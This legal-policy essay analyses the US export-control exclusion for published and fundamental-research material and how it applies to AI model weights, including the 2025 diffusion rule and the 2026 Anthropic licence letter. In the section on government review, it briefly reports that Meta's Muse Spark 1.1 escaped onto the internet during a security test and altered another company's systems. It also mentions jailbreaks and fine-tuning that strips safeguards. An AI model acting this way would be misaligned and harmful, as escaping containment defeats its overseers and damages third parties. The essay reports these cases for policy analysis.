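# The Fundamental Research Exclusion in US Export Law and Its Limits on Controlling AI

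## What US export rules leave uncontrolled, and how that applies to AI

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology, "dual-use" meaning that an item has both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export need not cross a border. If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague at the next desk, that release counts as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The term for this is a "deemed export", and it matters to any AI laboratory or university department with foreign staff. (US citizens and green-card holders are not foreign persons for this purpose.)

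Two linked rules, which together make up the exclusion, keep a large body of knowledge outside US export controls. Section 734.7 covers technology and software that is already published, and Section 734.8 covers technology and software that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The exclusion matters for AI mainly because of how it applies to model weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training and needs to produce useful output. Weights that anyone can download are generally exempt from export licensing, but the same weights can be subject to it if a company keeps them on a private server.

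### Why the exclusion comes before any licence question

An exporter first uses the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (Part 734 of the EAR) to determine whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within BIS's jurisdiction. Almost everything located in the United States or of US origin is, unless an exclusion applies. If neither the item nor the exporter's activity is subject to the EAR, the exporter has no obligations under them.

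If the item is subject to the EAR, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99. The exporter then works out whether the export needs a licence. For listed items, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* (2017) directs the exporter to a chart that matches the classification against the destination country. Further prohibitions depend on who will use the item and for what. Many items that are subject to the EAR need no licence.

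Because the exclusion applies at the jurisdiction stage, it is stronger than an exemption from licensing. A published algorithm has no ECCN and is not EAR99, so licence requirements for "items subject to the EAR" do not apply to it, whoever the recipient is. That includes requirements imposed by an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the military-intelligence provision behind one such letter, sent to the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, applies to items subject to the EAR.

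The exclusion is also BIS's choice. Part 734 describes how far the agency has exercised its legal authority and, under § 734.1(c), is not meant to define the limits of that authority.

### What counts as published, and what counts as about to be

Under § 734.7(a), unclassified technology or software is published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The paragraph lists examples:

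- subscriptions open to any individual who wants to buy one
- libraries open to the public
- unlimited distribution at a conference or trade show that the interested public can generally attend
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on a website that the public can reach
- submission of a manuscript, computer-readable dataset, algorithm or similar work, on the understanding that it will become public if accepted

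Submissions of this kind can go to co-authors, editors and reviewers at home or abroad, to researchers conducting fundamental research, and to organisers of open conferences. So an AI researcher can send an unpublished algorithm to a journal reviewer in Shanghai without a licence. Certain encryption software and files for making firearms stay subject to the EAR even when published. Price is no longer a test in itself. An older version of the rule, reproduced in *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) from COGR, an association of research universities, counted software as published if it was free or cost no more than reproduction and distribution.

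Section 734.8 protects work before it is published. Paragraph (c) defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share broadly, if the researchers have not accepted any proprietary or national security restrictions. Whether work counts as intended for publication depends on whether the researchers are free to publish it. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor reviews a draft to protect patents, provided this causes only a temporary delay, or to catch confidential information the sponsor supplied. It also still applies if scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres go through their institution's own release system.

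BIS explained how it applies the exclusion in a set of frequently asked questions, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). It presumes that research at an accredited US university is fundamental, though the facts can rebut that presumption. Research at a corporate laboratory can also qualify. A professor may tell a visiting Chinese scientist about unpublished results that qualify, but BIS adds that the professor should probably assume someone will debrief the visitor about anything of military value.

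The policy goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued in 1985. Many later regulations copied its definition of fundamental research. The current EAR wording comes from a final rule of June 2016 with the same title as the FAQs, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). BIS shortened the directive's definition without intending to change its scope, and added mathematics at an advisory committee's suggestion. The change that matters most for AI was the addition of software, which BIS made in response to public comments. BIS had proposed to cover only "technology" arising from fundamental research, but thirty-two commenters objected, some of them arguing that researchers can write findings in computer language as well as natural language.

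### Where the exclusion stops

Controlled inputs to fundamental research remain controlled. If a company lends its confidential model to a university for such research, and the parties agree that the company may keep the model out of any publication, the transfer is subject to the EAR even though the research results may not be. The exclusion does not cover physical goods. Two commenters on the 2015 draft of the current rule asked BIS to exempt commodities that result from fundamental research, and it refused. BIS gives the example of a joint US and British project on the Marburg virus, in which the two universities can discuss methods and findings freely but need a licence to ship virus samples. For an AI group, the equivalent of the samples is hardware.

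The exclusion does not cover results that a sponsor has the power to withhold. Under Note 2 to § 734.8(a), if a researcher, institution or company later decides to keep results restricted or proprietary, those results become subject to the EAR if they otherwise fall within its scope. BIS applies this rule even when an investigator voluntarily withholds something over security concerns. Only the withheld part changes status, and the change is not retroactive. Oddly, a laboratory that keeps its AI model weights private because it thinks them dangerous brings them under export control, which it could avoid by posting them.

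Sections 734.5 and 744.6 separately restrict US persons' support for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons and for certain military-intelligence uses. BIS stated in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) that these restrictions apply even when the assistance involves no item subject to the EAR. BIS added the military-intelligence restrictions in January 2021, after Congress authorised them. They cover Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with embargoed countries such as Iran, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An American engineer who knowingly helped a Chinese military-intelligence agency adapt a freely downloadable model could therefore need a licence, even though the model's weights do not require one.

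### Algorithms, code, weights and hosted access

*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025) describes how developers design a model's architecture, write it into code, and then train it by adjusting the weights until the outputs become useful. Architectures and supporting code are often public, or others can reverse-engineer them, so much of the commercial value lies in the weights. An algorithm in a journal article and source code in a public repository both count as published, but private source code remains subject to the EAR, and releasing it to a foreign colleague is a deemed export.

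Weights fit the EAR's definition of "technology" fairly well, since the term covers information needed to develop, produce or use an item. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls weights the cleanest fit for export control authority. The classification matters because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. BIS treated weights as technology when it created ECCN 4E091, a 2025 control on the weights of certain closed models.

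With hosted access, a user sends a prompt and gets an answer back, and the weights never leave the developer's servers. In an advisory opinion on cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that providing computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, though the restrictions on US persons still apply. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software when foreign customers run a program in the cloud without downloading it, but allowed that an export of technology might occur. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic departed from this approach by treating access as a release. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

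Hosted access has thus stayed uncontrolled because nothing was exported, rather than because anything was published. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Anthropic letter, suggests that the company might also have relied on § 734.7, which excepts widely disseminated software. That seems a stretch, because the test is whether the model is available to the public, and millions of people can use a hosted model without being able to obtain it.

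### One university model, three outcomes

Suppose a US university trains a language model with a company's money, and a doctoral student from China, who has no green card, works on the project.

**The team plans to release the weights.** The contract lets the researchers publish, and the sponsor reviews drafts only to protect patents and its own confidential information. Section 734.8 keeps the findings, code and weights outside the EAR from the start, so the student can work with all of them and the team can share them with a collaborator in Beijing before release. Once they are public, § 734.7 also excludes them.

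**If the sponsor holds a publication veto,** the research is not fundamental. Under BIS's FAQs, it is enough that the sponsor will consider during its review whether to hold the results as trade secrets, even if it would need the researchers' cooperation to do so. The weights and unpublished findings are subject to the EAR, and giving the student access to them is a deemed export. If the sponsor later clears everything and the team intends to publish it, the exclusion applies again, even before publication.

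**The team publishes the paper but keeps the weights.** The paper and the algorithm in it are outside the EAR. The weights come under the EAR when the university decides to keep them. The student's access before that decision is not a violation, but new access afterwards is a release. If the team never meant to share the weights, the weights were subject to the EAR from the start. Their status is less clear if the team is free to publish them but hasn't decided whether to, because § 734.8(b) equates intent with freedom to publish, while the FAQs refer to both being free to publish and intending to.

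An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, found that the existing controls on AI software were few, narrow and aimed at niche closed-weight systems. ECCN 4E091 applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (arithmetic steps), which is almost certainly beyond a university project. Mayer Brown also notes that the Trump administration has a policy of not enforcing the rule that created it. The withheld weights are therefore probably EAR99, and the Chinese student may well need no licence even where the sponsor has a veto. EAR99 items still need a licence for certain destinations, users and uses, and the government can add a requirement at short notice through an is-informed letter or a new list entry. For a model like this one, the exclusion mainly protects against future controls.

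### Cases the rules do not settle

BIS wrote its FAQs in 2016, and none of them mentions model weights. They answer some, but not all, questions about open models by analogy.

Publishing controlled technology for the first time does not appear to require a licence under the EAR. During the rulemaking that produced the 2016 text, one commenter observed that the definition seemed to let an exporter free controlled technology from the EAR by releasing it. Another called internet posting a "loophole", since the site might be obscure and the rule specified no minimum duration. BIS replied only that published technology is not subject to the EAR. The FAQs state that the EAR do not cover "technology that is made public by the transaction in question" and do not restrict anyone's ability to publish information, though a breach of contract or of classification rules can still bring penalties under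 other laws. On this reading, a company that had kept its weights secret could post them without a licence. This is consistent with BIS's 2025 statement, quoted in the LessWrong post *The Open Weight Paradox*, that the benefits of allowing publication of open weights without a licence "currently" outweigh the risks. BIS has not said whether the same protection covers a private copy sent before the launch, for instance to a foreign hosting firm.

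**Gated downloads.** Many developers make users fill in a form before downloading. If everyone who fills it in gets access, the form probably doesn't stop the material from counting as published, since BIS accepts that a library with physical access controls is open to the public. The case is harder if the developer chooses whom to approve. BIS treats an invitation-only scientific conference as open if every technically qualified person is eligible, the organisers select on competence or experience, and attendees may take notes. That would help a developer who admits all qualified researchers. But BIS said technology shown on factory tours could count as published only if the tours were open to all members of the public, "including your competitors". A developer who turns away rivals would struggle to meet that requirement.

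**Licence terms.** The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) that many open-weight models would count as published, depending on their licences. *The Open Weight Paradox* maintains that all of them qualify automatically. WilmerHale's view is closer to the text of the rule, which requires published material to be available without restrictions on further dissemination. A ban on redistribution is such a restriction on its face, though a ban on some uses, such as weapons design, is not. However, BIS has said that copyright protections are not restrictions of the relevant kind, and copyright already stops the reader of a journal article from handing out copies. A clause that only restates copyright therefore probably leaves the weights published, while a promise to keep them confidential would not. BIS has not specified how it would treat terms that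 fall between these two.

**Leaked weights.** A commenter on the 2015 draft pointed out that the definition of "published" does not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed, and said only that other laws and regulations deal with such cases. It did say that someone who breaks into a database and transfers controlled technology has caused the release, not the unwitting victim. BIS did not say whether stolen weights on a public file-sharing site have become "published", so that a stranger may pass them on or the developer may send its own copy abroad. Section 734.7 does not require the owner's consent, which favours treating them as published, but BIS has never confirmed that reading for stolen files.

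## How the 2025 and 2026 controls on AI models treated published weights

BIS wrote its first export control on AI model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, dealt mostly with advanced chips but also created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of certain closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered one company, Anthropic, to get a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models. Neither measure applied to published weights, and neither is still in force.

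### What ECCN 4E091 controlled

The entry covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered training computation a reasonable proxy for capability but acknowledged that better measures might appear. It counted operations used for pre-training and fine-tuning, but not for collecting and curating data. In the technical note's example, a simple network layer with N weights takes 2N operations to process one training example and another 4N to work backwards and adjust the weights, so training on D examples takes 6ND operations. By this formula, a model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

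BIS also set a rule for counting the training operations of models that learn from other models' output. If more than a tenth of the operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to its total. It also had to add the operations used to train the generating model, unless that model's weights were published. Training on the output of a model with published weights therefore added less to the total than training on a closed model's output.

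Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume that applications should be denied, except those for 18 listed allies and partners, including Canada, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered in those places or in the United States mostly did not need to apply. A licence exception let them receive weights, and hold them anywhere except Macau and arms-embargoed countries such as China, if they adopted specified security measures. BIS also waived the deemed-export requirement for these companies' employees, so a Chinese engineer at an American laboratory could work on controlled weights without a licence. It placed no new limits on people using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send prompts to the model.

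The control also applied to foreign developers. Under a "foreign direct product" rule, weights produced abroad became subject to the EAR if the training cluster used chips or servers covered by certain control list entries. BIS thought nobody could reach 10²⁶ operations without such hardware. A French company that trained a closed model in Paris on these chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to an Indian customer, unless it had published them.

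BIS singled out weights because a model's architecture and code are of little use without them, and to train new ones an adversary would need thousands of advanced chips, which BIS was restricting separately. Holding the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. Because weights are easy to copy, BIS worried that even one diversion could become permanent. These concerns apply at least as strongly to weights that a developer posts online, so BIS had to explain why it left those out.

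### How open releases loosened the control on closed models

Two notes to entry 4E091 set out what it did not control. Note 1 began by excluding published weights, as § 734.7 already did. The rest of the notes also excluded some unpublished weights.

Note 2 compared closed models with the most advanced published model. BIS would estimate how many operations it would take to match that model on a range of common benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. The control did not apply to any closed model trained with fewer operations. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when they could download a better one. An exporter could rely on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a classification.

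Each stronger open release could raise this figure, and BIS specified that algorithmic progress should not lower it. The definition of "published" does not depend on the developer's nationality, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened the US control on American closed models by releasing a strong enough open model.

The preamble to the rule describes the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the test in the entry counts operations, which measure a model's power only roughly. BIS observed that proprietary techniques let closed developers get more capability from the same computation, so a closed model could have outperformed every open model and still fallen below the Note 2 figure.

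Note 1 also covered models made by privately training published weights further. These stayed uncontrolled if the extra training used no more than 2.5×10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the Note 2 figure, whichever was higher. The preamble gives the fixed number as 2×10²⁵, but the entry is the regulation itself, so its number governed. The discrepancy could have mattered for models near the threshold. For example, if the Note 2 figure was 8×10²⁵ and a company trained a published model of that size for another 2.2×10²⁵ operations, the total of 1.02×10²⁶ would be just over the threshold. The model would be controlled under the preamble's number but not under the entry's.

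With a Note 2 figure of 1.6×10²⁶, the allowance is a quarter of that, 4×10²⁵, and the notes work out as follows:

| Model | Total operations | Controlled by 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, trained from scratch | 1.5×10²⁶ | No, below the Note 2 figure |
| Closed, trained from scratch | 1.7×10²⁶ | Yes |
| Published model of 1.4×10²⁶, plus 3×10²⁵ in private | 1.7×10²⁶ | No, within the allowance |
| Published model of 1.4×10²⁶, plus 5×10²⁵ in private | 1.9×10²⁶ | Yes, unless the developer publishes the result |

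Two of these models have the same total, but only the one trained from scratch needs a licence. If a better open model raised the Note 2 figure to 2×10²⁶, both controlled models would no longer need a licence, even though their developers had not changed them.

### Why BIS left open weights alone "for now"

BIS gave three reasons for not controlling open weights. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power. And it concluded that "for now" the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks. With open weights, small research groups could study safety and work on defences against cyberattacks, small companies could build products that the big laboratories lacked the expertise to make, such as translation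 tools, and governments and independent researchers could examine the models for dangers.

The first two reasons described the state of the field in January 2025 and could stop being true as it changed. BIS acknowledged this, citing a July 2024 report on models with widely available weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. In line with that report, BIS wrote that the government would keep monitoring the risks of open models and consider what to do if those risks grew.

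Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, offers a more practical explanation, that nobody can contain weights once they are public. This is a good argument against licensing copies of a model already in circulation, but a weaker one against controlling the first release, when the developer still has the only copy. To control that release, BIS would have had to amend § 734.7 as well as delete Note 1, because § 734.7 would still have kept published weights outside the EAR. BIS has made such an amendment for certain encryption software.

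### How the rule ended

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The rule legally remained in effect, though many people took the announcement as its end, and the Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic letter treats it as rescinded from that date. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

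Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was a rule, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts. GAO answered in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of May 12. Commerce argued that it had only announced the start of a process. GAO agreed about the planned rescission, but found that the refusal to enforce the diffusion rule was a final policy that Commerce had to submit to Congress. It also confirmed that the rule remained in effect until BIS finished rescinding it. Companies with large closed models were therefore subject for 18 months to a licence requirement that the government had said it would not enforce.

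The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026. It did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly restricts remote computing for Chinese companies and in which BIS noted that it had never enforced the diffusion rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that ECCN 4E091 is gone, while a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of one chip rule survive. Unpublished weights no longer have their own entry, but they are still subject to the EAR and are probably EAR99 unless another entry describes them. The foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to items in 4E091, so it now covers nothing. Published weights were outside the EAR throughout.

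### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about two models it had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Reddie, Amazon had told the administration that one of its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. The concern was that attackers could use the jailbreak to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak also affected models that had been on the market for months.

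The main requirement, quoted in a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026), was that Anthropic apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models, including deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered every foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, whom the diffusion rule would have exempted. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

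Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown thought that public information about the models gave some factual support for finding such a risk, but knew of no precedent for using that finding to require a licence for every country and every use. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used is-informed letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers.

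Four members of the House of Representatives questioned the order in a June 18 letter, asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

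The members also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted. Under ECCN 4E091, BIS would have had to make a similar comparison, at least in terms of operations, because Note 2 exempted closed models that were behind the best open one. Lutnick's letter contained no such test. If a downloadable model could already do what worried the government, the order would have restricted Anthropic's customers without keeping the capability from anyone else.

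The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide.

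### Is using a hosted model an export?

The order only made sense if giving someone access to a hosted model counts as exporting it, which contradicts BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing. Mayer Brown notes that three opinions containing that advice, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on the agency's website when Lutnick wrote. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

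The Harvard Law Review essay adds an argument from BIS's 2016 rulemaking, in which the agency explained that potential access to technology does not release it, because access alone reveals nothing. Commerce would most likely reply that access to a model can reveal a good deal. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay answers with an analogy to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though engineers can laboriously recover source code from it.

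That analogy covers only half of the order, though, because sending object code to someone abroad is an export. For users abroad, the better objection is that the model never leaves the country. Its answers do leave, however, and Rozenshtein has suggested that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This seems the most plausible way to treat hosted AI as an export under the existing rules, but it would justify restricting particular answers rather than the whole models named in Lutnick's letter.

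The critics have the better case under the existing texts. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, went further and called the letter so badly drafted that it "might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", Gizmodo reported. Lutnick required a licence only for exports and transfers, so if chatting with a model is neither, Anthropic could have left both models running. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which left the legal question unsettled.

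### Whether the letter could have reached published weights

If Anthropic had posted the weights of both models before June 12, the order would almost certainly have failed, because Section 744.22(b) applies only to items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. Running the models on Anthropic's own servers would not have changed this. Even if giving users access to a model counts as releasing it, these models would already have been public. The order could still have covered anything Anthropic had not published, such as a privately fine-tuned version.

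The other legal ground is less clear, because Congress gave the Commerce Department broader authority than BIS has chosen to use. Commerce could argue that the Act allows interim controls on an emerging technology even after publication. But Lutnick relied on the EAR's own definitions of export and release, and the exclusion applies to those. To control published weights, BIS would first have to amend § 734.7, which an is-informed letter to one company does not do.

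Publishing a model's weights might not defeat Rozenshtein's theory, because it does not publish every answer the model could give. If a US company ran an open model for a foreign customer and the model produced unpublished instructions for making a controlled item, BIS could argue that the company had exported the instructions. But anyone could still download the weights for free, so the customer could generate the same answer without the company.

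The outcome would have been less certain if the letter had arrived while Anthropic was still preparing an open release. The weights would then have been subject to the EAR, and Anthropic would have needed a licence to send them privately to a foreign partner. On a literal reading of BIS's FAQs, it could have responded to the order by posting both models' weights publicly without a licence, though few companies would risk criminal penalties to test that reading.

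## The case for narrowing the exclusion

The rule has an obvious gap if Anthropic could have avoided a licence requirement by posting its weights publicly. Under ECCN 4E091, a US company would have needed a licence to sell the weights of a large closed model to a laboratory in Shanghai, but the laboratory could have downloaded the same file for free if the company had published it. Few companies would give up their revenue just to avoid a licence, but a company whose business already depends on open releases would give up very little. *Beyond Export Controls*, from the University of Virginia's National Security Policy Center, lists open-weight models among the things that "fall outside any licensing regime" and urges policymakers to look for ways to regulate transfers of weights.

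### Why publication is different from a sale

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. A developer that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, limit or cut off users, improve the safeguards and, in the worst case, switch the model off. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. The new holder can retrain it, connect it to other tools and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. The paper sorts AI systems into three tiers and opposes open weights only for the top tier, so that research, auditing and local use can continue with the rest.

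Safeguards are also unreliable once a model is published. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, explains that users can remove them by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on new data). Users can also weaken safeguards this way by accident, and standard tests often miss the change. Licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models despite this.

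A government can reverse a mistaken delay a month later, but nobody can take back a release that turns out to be a mistake, which is a good reason to check a model before publication. How long a delay this justifies depends on how dangerous the model is. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that widespread catastrophic misuse of open models had not yet occurred, but argued that waiting for clear evidence of harm could have serious consequences.

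More recently, a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party described an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer had found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees put the cost of removing the model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cited public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks had used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. These cases support the claim that open weights can be dangerous, but they don't show that a US rule on publication would have helped, since both models are Chinese.

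### Licensing publication, or only reviewing it

People who accept the irreversibility argument disagree about how to act on it. One option is a licensing system, under which a developer may not publish until the government agrees. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how such a system could borrow from how US agencies certify aircraft, approve drugs in stages and prevent nuclear accidents. *MAIAM* would ban open release for its top tier.

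Others want risks assessed before release but oppose export licences. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that licences would end open access by forcing developers to check every user's identity, and that foreign adversaries would still get the models through theft or intermediaries. It proposes that developers assess each model under independent oversight, release the riskiest only to vetted researchers, and keep the rest open to everyone. Özcan and colleagues also want release in tiers, based on demonstrated safety.

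MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea", but thinks the government should review them as it reviews closed models and ban those that fail. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks it should undergo the same testing as a closed model.

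The usual objection is that a review is pointless if users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. I think a better reply is that reviewers should judge what the model can do without its safeguards, a principle that a 2024 bill included in its definition. On enforcement, MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. Enforcement through these companies works best for the largest models, which few people can run at home. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

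### Two kinds of published file that BIS still controls

BIS has already made two exceptions to § 734.7. The first, in § 734.7(b), keeps published encryption software in ECCN 5D002 subject to the EAR until it meets the conditions in § 742.15(b). The source code must be publicly available. If it uses non-standard cryptography, meaning proprietary or unpublished methods, the publisher must also email BIS and the National Security Agency a copy or the web address. Once these conditions are met, the source code is no longer subject to the EAR, and neither is the corresponding object code if it is also public. Published object code remains controlled if its source code is not public. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR even when an electronic copy of the same code is not.

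This shows that BIS can keep jurisdiction over a whole class of published files. It is a weak precedent for licensing weights, because publishers need nobody's approval and most no longer have to send a notice. Under a similar rule for weights, the government would learn what had been published but could not stop a release unless BIS required notice some weeks beforehand. The SIIA, a software industry association, has urged the government not to treat AI models like dual-use encryption software. *The Open Weight Paradox* adds that the encryption controls of the 1990s failed because code is easy to copy.

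The second exception, § 734.7(c), was added in 2020 and covers software and technology for making certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, when posted online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. Giving notice does not remove such a file from the EAR. Because a public website can be reached from every country, anyone who posts the file on one needs the licences the rules require for all destinations. An ordinary article about gunsmithing stays outside the EAR because a machine cannot use it directly to make a gun.

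Weights resemble these gun files more than they resemble encryption code. A computer loads weights and produces a working model, much as a printer loads a file and produces a receiver. A "ready to load" test would also leave papers and descriptions of algorithms uncontrolled. But a gun file makes one product, which BIS already controls, and an engineer can identify that product by inspecting the file. A general model has thousands of lawful uses, and somebody has to test it to find the dangerous uses. The firearm exception is therefore a good precedent for the form of a control on weights, but it does little to help BIS decide which weights to control.

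### Who could change the rule

BIS could narrow the exclusion itself, since § 734.1(c) leaves it room to use more of its authority, and it made both existing exceptions by regulation. It would need to do more than add a paragraph on weights to § 734.7, though:

- Section 734.8 has no exceptions for encryption or firearms. If BIS left it alone, a laboratory could argue that its weights came from fundamental research and were still outside the EAR.
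- With ECCN 4E091 gone, published weights would probably become EAR99, as unpublished ones are. BIS would have to write a new entry to require a licence for most destinations.
- BIS would have to decide whether posting a file counts as exporting it to every country. If it does, even an EAR99 model could need a licence, because people in embargoed countries can download it.

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS considerable room to narrow the exclusion. Cremean explains that Congress drafted the Act broadly, with emerging technologies and China in mind, and that courts tend to uphold agencies' export decisions. When the government identifies an emerging technology for control under the Act, it must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well they would limit its spread abroad. Cremean concludes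 that many controls on AI software would do badly on these factors. A control on first release would at least limit spread abroad better than a control on weights already in circulation.

BIS can also move quickly by issuing an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has answered public comments. It used one for its November 2026 restrictions on remote computing, the law firm Wiley reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

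Some members of Congress have doubted that BIS has enough authority. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) warned that BIS lacked "clear legal authority" over AI systems, so a company could sell its best one to China without applying for a licence. Eight months later, BIS created ECCN 4E091 without a new statute, which weakens that argument as it applies to model weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the end of the diffusion rule did not change the underlying law. BIS probably does need a new statute to control Americans' work on AI beyond the weapons and military-intelligence activities it already covers. A permanent testing requirement for every powerful model, exported or not, would also need one. Any rule on publication, whoever wrote it, would have to survive a free-speech challenge.

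### Four ways to draw the line

The proposed designs use different tests, so they would catch different models. The table applies each design to four hypothetical releases, assuming BIS has removed the exclusion for whatever that design covers.

| Release | Training threshold (10²⁶ operations) | Capability test | Biology list | Government review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 3×10²⁶ operations, no dangerous abilities | Caught | Not caught | Not caught | Delayed, then released |
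| Small model that designs pathogens, 10²³ operations | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught if small models must apply |
| Skilled hacking model, 5×10²⁵ operations | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught if the tests cover hacking |
| Paper on a better training method | Not covered | Probably not covered | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |

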